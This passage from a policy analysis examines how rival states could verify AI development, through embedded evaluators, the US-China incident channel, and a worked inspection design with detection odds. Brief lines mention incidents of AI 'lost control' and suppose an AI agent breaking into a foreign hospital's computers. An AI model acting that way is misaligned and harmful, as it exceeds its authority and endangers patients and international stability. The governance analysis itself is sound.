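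Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar criticism, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, welcomes the work but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That omission matters most for comparison with a treaty, because treaty verification means checking whether the parties keep specific promises.

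In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the dismissals give worried employees a reason to say less to assessors.

Financial ties to AI companies may also affect evaluators' independence. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argue against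 such commercial ties. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily access may be similar, but a bank cannot choose its examiners or dismiss them. OpenAI links its programme to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six technology companies accepted outside assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls 80 incidents of lost control. A lawsuit is more forceful than the voluntary accord because a court can order a company to produce documents.

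### From a workshop in 2023 to the US-China dialogue

Governments have done much less with each other. In 2023 OpenAI and a research laboratory at Berkeley held a workshop on confidence-building between states. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* lists six groups of measures and is frank about their weaknesses:

- Crisis hotlines help only if someone answers. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, China's military refused a call from the American defence secretary.
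- Governments could share reports of incidents, but the participants had not settled what counts as an incident.
- Developers could publish "system cards" with a model's uses, limits and test results. Outsiders often cannot repeat the tests, and a hostile state may exaggerate or understate its models' abilities.
- Watermarks could identify AI-generated images and text, but forgers can remove or imitate them.
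- Rivals could test models together or rehearse a crisis, though even simulations are hard to organise when trust is low.
- Developers could share data and tests on dangerous requests, within the limits of export law.

American and Chinese officials discussed some of these risks in Switzerland in 2024. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks in its first months.

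In May 2026, before President Trump's visit to Beijing, American officials began to explore an emergency channel. They were alarmed by Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, and a senior official said the channel's form was still undecided. In September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, each government published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

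| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

The names differ largely because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead. The difference could still cause a dispute if one side later claims that an incident involved a system too simple to be covered. China and India had a similar problem when they agreed on rules for their border without agreeing where it was.

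The United States and China had not defined which incidents to report through their AI communication channel, or what information to exchange, when InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) appeared at the end of September. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries were establishing the channel and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 12 November EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

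Some Americans doubt that the talks can or should go further. David Sacks believes China cannot be trusted or verified, which would rule out an arms control agreement. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times in May that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on AI governance. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The United States is ahead and China believes it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits. McGuire still sees some value in dialogue to help both governments understand the risks.

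His reasoning applies less strongly to an incident channel, which doesn't limit anyone's models. Like the Incidents at Sea Agreement, it deals with accidents both sides want to avoid. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, China could mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack, and a quick call might prevent retaliation.

Before that call can happen, the company must notice the incident and report it to its government, and the government must pass the report on. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents. If each of the three steps had an 80 percent chance of success, a figure invented for illustration, Beijing would hear of only 51 percent of serious American incidents. The Hugging Face attack would not have led to a call, at least while it was under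 way, because the company had not yet noticed it.

### What a rival could rely on

Under most of these measures, a rival would receive statements rather than evidence. Using the same invented figures, suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a serious American incident in a given year. If no warning arrives, it should still put the chance that an incident has happened at about 11 percent. Beijing also could not tell whether the American government honestly knew of no incident or had decided to keep quiet about one.

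| Measure | What the rival receives | Value as verification |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | A message from the other government | None by itself; it can prompt questions |
| Exchange of testing methods | Procedures | None yet, but later results become comparable |
| System card | The developer's own results | Weak, unless outsiders can repeat the tests |
| Report by an embedded evaluator | The findings of someone the developer chose | Moderate for the public at home, weaker for a foreign rival |
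| Rival's own test of a public model | Direct results | Strong for abilities it finds in that model, none for unreleased ones |
| Joint test of an unreleased model | Results that both sides watched | Potentially strong, but untried between hostile states |

An embedded evaluator's report is less useful abroad because a Chinese official has little reason to trust an American nonprofit that an American company selected. The 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI avoided that problem because each company ran its own tests on the other's models. The exchange is therefore a better starting point for two governments, even though METR learns far more as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic.

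A rival tester would also need proof that the model it tests is the one the company uses. A developer could present a weaker version, much as a host under Open Skies might have supplied an aircraft with poor cameras. Hashes of the model's files, recorded during training, could link the tested copy to the declared training run. The tester would need further checks on the company's internal servers to show that the same copy runs there, and these would expose far more than the test itself. Anthropic keeps its models' architecture from METR, an evaluator it chose and trusts, so it would be very unlikely to show more to inspectors from China.

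## A worked design for mutual AI inspections

Suppose two rival states, Northland and Southland, agree to inspect each other's AI development. Each promises to declare any training run of more than 5 × 10²⁶ operations before it starts, and to test the finished model for dangerous abilities before deploying it. Neither accepts a limit on how capable its models may become. Each has 20 large data centres with 145,000 chips apiece, so one data centre can complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. These figures and the detection rates below are invented, but they show how the parts of such an agreement depend on each other.

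### Scope

Both states declare every data centre with more than 10,000 chips, and they add up all the operations used to train a model, wherever the training took place. The Vienna Document used a similar threshold for military exercises but did not add related exercises together, so states could stay below the threshold by splitting one exercise into several.

An undeclared data centre just below the cut-off would need about four years to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Ten of them working together would need less than five months, so the two states must also declare smaller sites that train a model jointly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, estimates that intelligence services can probably find sites with around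 10,000 H100-class chips. *How to Catch a GPU* uses the same figure but notes that it comes from a single analysis and that active concealment needs more study.

Neither state may exempt a data centre on national security grounds, just as Open Skies did not let states exempt territory on those grounds. If Northland could close three military data centres to inspectors, it would put a secret run in one of them, and inspectors would find nothing at the other 17. Northland can still limit what inspectors see. The MIRI draft would let sensitive sites rely more on automatic monitoring and less on foreign inspectors, though it acknowledges that other parties may find this unfair.

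Northland might also move chips from a declared site to a secret one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes asking owners at short notice to return randomly chosen chips. Suppose Northland has diverted 50,000 of its 2.9 million declared chips and Southland asks for 100 by serial number. The chance that at least one of them is among the diverted chips is:

1 − (1 − 50,000/2,900,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 82 percent

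The deadline has to be short, or Northland could fetch the chip from the secret site. The method also fails for chips that were never on the register. According to the MIRI draft, smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China.

### Instruments

Each data centre gets cameras at its exits, a power recorder on every rack of chips, and a small secured cluster for recomputing parts of declared training runs. Open Skies also fixed a short list of sensors in advance, but its parties then took years to allow digital cameras. Northland and Southland should therefore specify what a device must measure and how precisely, rather than name a technology.

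Inspections need not wait until every device is ready. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately, but that most of the technical methods need years of research. They add that closer physical access can often make up for missing technology.

Neither state will trust equipment that the other built alone, so Southland builds the recorders to a published design, and Northland takes apart a random sample before installing the rest.

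Suppose Southland delivers 100 recorders and Northland dismantles 20. If Southland has hidden transmitters in five, Northland has a 68 percent chance of finding at least one. If Southland has hidden a transmitter in only one, the chance is 20 percent. Dismantling therefore discourages a large scheme but not a single bugged device. The recorders should also have no network connection, and officials from both sides should read out the data together. Southland needs protection too, because Northland could tamper with the recorders after installing them. Baker and colleagues suggest using enclosures that show signs of tampering and having inspectors regularly check a random sample of them.

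A joint commission of engineers would certify each type of device, as the Open Skies parties certified cameras. Teams from both countries should first get 60 days to try to defeat the device at a test site. The certificate should expire after a year, because a recorder that works on this year's chips may misread next year's. A state that objects to a renewal would have to give a technical reason within 30 days, so that it could not block an update by staying silent. The MIRI draft has a useful emergency rule that lets the head of its technical body change some thresholds at once, though the change lapses after 30 days unless the leading states approve it.

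### Quota

Each state accepts six routine visits a year and may make six, following the Open Skies principle that no state conducts more flights than it must accept. Southland picks six different sites at random. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a paper on inspecting satellites for nuclear warheads, compares this kind of sampling to drawing from an urn without replacement.

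If one of Northland's 20 data centres is breaking the rules, and a visit to it has a 50 percent chance of exposing the violation, the yearly chance of detection is:

6/20 × 0.5 = 15 percent

If the violation continues for three years, the chance rises to 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 percent. The table compares this with other cases.

| Visits a year | Violating sites | Detection in one year | Detection over three years |
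|---|---|---|---|
| 6, at random | 1 | 15% | 39% |
| 12, at random | 1 | 30% | 66% |
| 6, at random | 2 | 28% | 63% |
| 6, at random | 4 | 49% | 87% |
| 6, aimed at five suspected sites | 1 | 50% | 88% |

Whether 15 percent is enough depends on what Northland would lose if caught. With the values used earlier to illustrate Coe and Vaynman's model, the observing state needed a detection chance of at least one third. Six random visits would fall far short of that, and twelve would fall slightly short.

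Outside evidence helps more than extra visits. If satellite images, purchase records or a whistleblower narrow the search to five sites, Southland can visit all of them with one visit left over. Its chance of detection rises to 50 percent, well above the chance from twelve random visits. The gain disappears if the evidence is wrong, for example because Northland planted it to draw inspectors away from the real site.

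Northland could narrow the search by rewiring some of its data centres. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links to each other but only slow links to the outside. Such a group can answer customers' questions but cannot efficiently join a large training run. If Northland rewired 12 data centres like this, and inspectors could confirm that the links stayed slow, Southland could use its six visits on the other eight, and its yearly chance of detection would be about 38 percent. Northland might accept this in return for fewer inspections, though it would lose the freedom to switch those chips to training.

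If Southland never visits a site twice in a year, an operator knows after one inspection that it will not be inspected again that year. Southland can fix this by choosing the sixth site from all 20, including those it has already visited. Operators then cannot rule out a second visit, and the chance of detection falls only from 15 to 14.7 percent.

None of these figures applies to a 21st data centre that Northland has left off its list. Southland can therefore also make two challenge visits a year to any place it suspects, and Northland cannot refuse these visits, as under the Vienna Document.

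### Notice

The 72 hours' notice required by Open Skies was a tolerable compromise for monitoring tanks, because moving a division takes trains, fuel and crews that other observers may notice. But a data centre operator can stop a training run in seconds and move the files elsewhere, and the chips look the same afterwards.

Suppose a secret run lasts 100 days and inspectors can recognise it only while it is under way. The yearly chance of detection drops from 15 percent to:

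6/20 × 100/365 × 0.5 ≈ 4 percent

With 72 hours' notice, the chance of catching a banned training run drops almost to zero. The operator can save a checkpoint, switch to permitted work and resume after the inspectors leave, which delays the run by about a week. Short runs are even harder to catch. The MIRI draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, and it calculates that 10,000 H100 chips could complete one in 1.2 days. An operator could finish two between the notice and the inspectors' arrival.

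Inspections don't need to be a surprise if the data centres keep continuous records. At 72 chips a rack, each data centre has about 2,000 racks. If a recorder on each rack stores one four-byte reading a second, a year of readings for the whole site takes up about 250 gigabytes, which fits on a single drive. The operator also sends Southland a hash of each checkpoint as soon as it exists. Inspectors who arrive three days after the notice can then examine what the chips were doing in the months before it. A gap in the readings has to count as a finding, since an operator could otherwise just unplug the recorder.

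The records could also be useful between visits. Suppose software inside each data centre checked the readings, had a 20 percent chance of noticing a violation, and sent out only an alarm. If the software and the inspectors tended to miss different things, the yearly chance of detection would rise from 15 to 32 percent, slightly more than if the number of visits were doubled.

Inspectors still have to visit the site to confirm that no cable bypasses the recorders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspections as feasible today but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring, so the records would cover the time between visits. Inspectors could also check seals and count racks between visits by directing a live video tour of the building, another method that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes.

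With these records in place, the two states can keep the 72-hour notice period, which gives the host time to arrange visas and cover unrelated equipment. Southland names the site only when its team lands, and the team must be able to reach it within 12 hours.

### Data sharing

After each visit, both governments receive the same signed report, just as both sides received copies of the pictures under Open Skies. The governments cannot share the underlying data in the same way, because a rival with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can use the model, whereas a photograph of an air base does not let a rival copy the base.

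The weights therefore never leave Northland's control, even when inspectors recompute parts of a run in the secured cluster. Baker and colleagues describe how the host shields the room against radio signals, watches the screens and checks that nobody carries out a storage device. If the inspectors need more than a pass-or-fail result, the host can release more detail step by step, but even a few kilobytes could reveal a valuable algorithm.

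The MIRI draft is less cautious here. Inspectors could not take data out of the building, but the technical body could ask for checkpoints, including the finished model. If that body kept them in one place, intelligence services would want to steal them. Northland and Southland should leave out the provision on checkpoints.

Customer data needs separate rules. To check that chips were answering questions and not training a model, inspectors may need to rerun some of those questions, which could contain medical records or company secrets. Many customers also want the operator to delete their data. Baker and colleagues list several ways to reduce the conflict, and the two states could combine them as follows:

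1. The operator records a hash of every customer request and answer.
2. Each day, inspectors pick some of the hashes at random, without seeing the contents.
3. The operator keeps the chosen records for a year, encrypted and inside its own country, and deletes the rest after seven days.
4. Large customers may store their own records and produce them on request. Small customers need only confirm that their use was genuine.

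If 2 percent of the records were false, a random sample of 150 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false record. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would cost about 0.01 percent as much as running the model, so the main constraint is privacy. The exemption for small customers creates a loophole, because an operator could invent thousands of them. Inspectors would have to choose a few at random and check that they exist.

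### Disputes

Inspections also produce false alarms. Suppose 5 percent of visits to an honest site turn up something that looks like a violation. With six visits in each state, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 percent

The chance of at least one false alarm over three years is 84 percent. Raising the quota to twelve visits in each state would improve detection but would also raise the yearly chance of a false alarm to 71 percent. So even if both states are honest, one will probably have reason to suspect the other within a few years.

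Most alarms will be false. Suppose Southland thinks there is a 10 percent chance that one of Northland's 20 sites is breaking the rules. If a random visit then raises an alarm, the chance that the site is in violation is only about 5 percent. The chance is much higher if other evidence had already pointed to that site. If Southland had put the chance of a violation at 50 percent and narrowed the search to five sites, an alarm at one of them would raise the chance of a violation there to 53 percent.

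A second test of a different kind can separate real violations from false alarms. The proposal for inspecting satellites relies on such a test, checking for an afterglow of gamma rays if the first measurement suggests a warhead. In the random case above, suppose the second test confirms 90 percent of real violations and wrongly confirms 1 percent of false alarms. If both tests are positive, the chance of a real violation rises from 5 to 82 percent. Repeating the first test would help less, because whatever caused a false alarm, such as chips that round numbers differently, could easily cause it again.

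The two states should agree on this procedure before the first visit, when neither knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused and both have reason to want fair rules. If they waited until after an alarm, Southland would demand wide access and Northland would offer as little as possible. A fallback agreed in advance helped keep the quarrel at Votkinsk short, while some Open Skies disputes lasted for years.

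Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to an unclear finding. With invented deadlines, the procedure could run like this:

| Deadline | Step | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Both sides seal copies of the relevant records | Almost none |
| Day 5 | The host explains, and engineers from both states discuss the explanation in the joint commission | Staff time |
| Day 10 | Inspectors run a second, different test at the site, outside the quota | Some disruption |
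| Day 20 | The secured cluster releases more detailed results, and inspectors may read parts of the code | Possible loss of secrets |
| Day 30 | The host switches off the chips in question, or accepts extra visits for a year | Lost income |

The five-day deadline for an explanation comes from the MIRI draft, which halves the ten days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A pause comes last because it is expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, switching off a whole data centre costs about $7 million a day, so a 30-day pause over a false alarm would cost about $210 million. But a secret 100-day run would get 30 percent closer to completion while the procedure was under way. Southland may therefore demand an immediate pause if the records show that a large undeclared run is still going on.

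The procedure should also establish who was responsible for a violation. A cloud customer may have deceived the operator, or the operator may have deceived its government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring each of them to report violations it could reasonably be expected to notice, so that failing to report counts against it.

### Exit

Either state may leave with 12 months' notice, twice the period in Open Skies. The other state needs that time to prepare for the loss of its only inspections, although AI changes faster than military aircraft, which could be a reason for a shorter period. Visits continue throughout the notice period. Northland could still expel the inspectors sooner, and Southland would have to treat that as a warning.

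New START inspections never resumed after the pandemic, so any suspension on health or safety grounds should end automatically after 90 days unless both sides renew it. The agreement should run for five years, and the two governments should be able to extend it without a new vote in parliament, as under New START.

When the agreement ends, each side takes back its own equipment, and officials from both sides destroy the stored customer records together. Otherwise a state could join, collect information about its rival and keep that information after leaving.

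### Two published designs

Northland and Southland's agreement covers only two states and one kind of obligation. Two published proposals are more ambitious. The first is an inspectorate that Andersson Sundén and colleagues at the Alva Myrdal Centre outlined in June 2026. They set aside whether the United States and China would sign a treaty and ask what inspections it would need. The other is the inspection articles in the MIRI draft, which aims to stop any country from developing superintelligence.

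| | Alva Myrdal Centre | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | A new international organisation | A technical body, plus separate American and Chinese efforts |
| Routine monitoring | Data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, with voluntary reports from data centres | Continuous checks inside every site with computing power above that of 16 H100 chips |
| What starts a challenge inspection | An automatic alarm when computing activity looks unusual | Credible information and the agreement of both the United States and China |
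| Speed and number | Not specified | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 a year in each country |

The most original idea in the Alva Myrdal design is the automatic alarm, which lets a computer start an inspection so that no government has to make the accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states rarely demand a formal challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector.

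But governments would still have to agree on how sensitive the alarm should be. If the network checked 40 data centres every day, and each check had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, it would trigger about 15 needless inspections a year, more than all the routine visits in the worked example. A less sensitive alarm would miss more violations. The network would also depend on data that the host can influence, and a violator would not volunteer reports from the site where it was breaking the rules. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the alarm settings and access rules to later work, which makes the design hard to judge.

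Another weakness they acknowledge is that inspectors who become good at the job could leave for the companies they used to inspect. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Northland and Southland could borrow engineers from their own industries, as Argentina and Brazil do for nuclear inspections, but those engineers might later use what they had seen.

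The MIRI draft is far more specific, and its continuous checks are more likely to catch a violation than occasional visits are. A 15 percent chance of detection per year would make little sense in an agreement whose drafters believe that one successful violation could kill everyone.

Its challenge inspections have a serious flaw, however. They need consensus in an executive council that at first consists of the United States and China, so either country can veto an inspection of its own territory. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. The two countries would still run their own intelligence efforts, but these don't include a right to enter buildings.

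Inspectors might also get in too late. In the 24 hours allowed for granting access, a hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips would get most of the way through a banned run, though inspectors could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. If the accuser first asked for an explanation and waited the full five days, the site could complete four runs. The low threshold makes hidden sites more likely, since 16 H100 chips cost only about $500,000 in 2025. The draft acknowledges that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

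The enforcement provisions may deter states from signing more than any other part of the draft. Parties would have to gather their chips in registered sites, partly because such sites are easier to disable, and the draft permits sabotage or military strikes against a violator as a last resort. A state that left would have to give up or destroy its large clusters. By registering its sites, a government would give its rivals a list of targets, the danger that made the Soviet Union wary of aerial photography in 1955. Scher and colleagues reply that any state would act against a threat to its survival anyway, and that explicit rules make misuse of force less likely. This argument is reasonable if both governments already share the researchers' view of the threat. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

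Parts of both designs are useful for two rivals with a narrower aim. Southland could use an automatic alarm to decide where to send its routine visits, so that a false alarm would use up one of its six visits rather than start a crisis. Southland could also judge the evidence itself, as the United States and China would under the MIRI draft, without needing Northland's consent to look.
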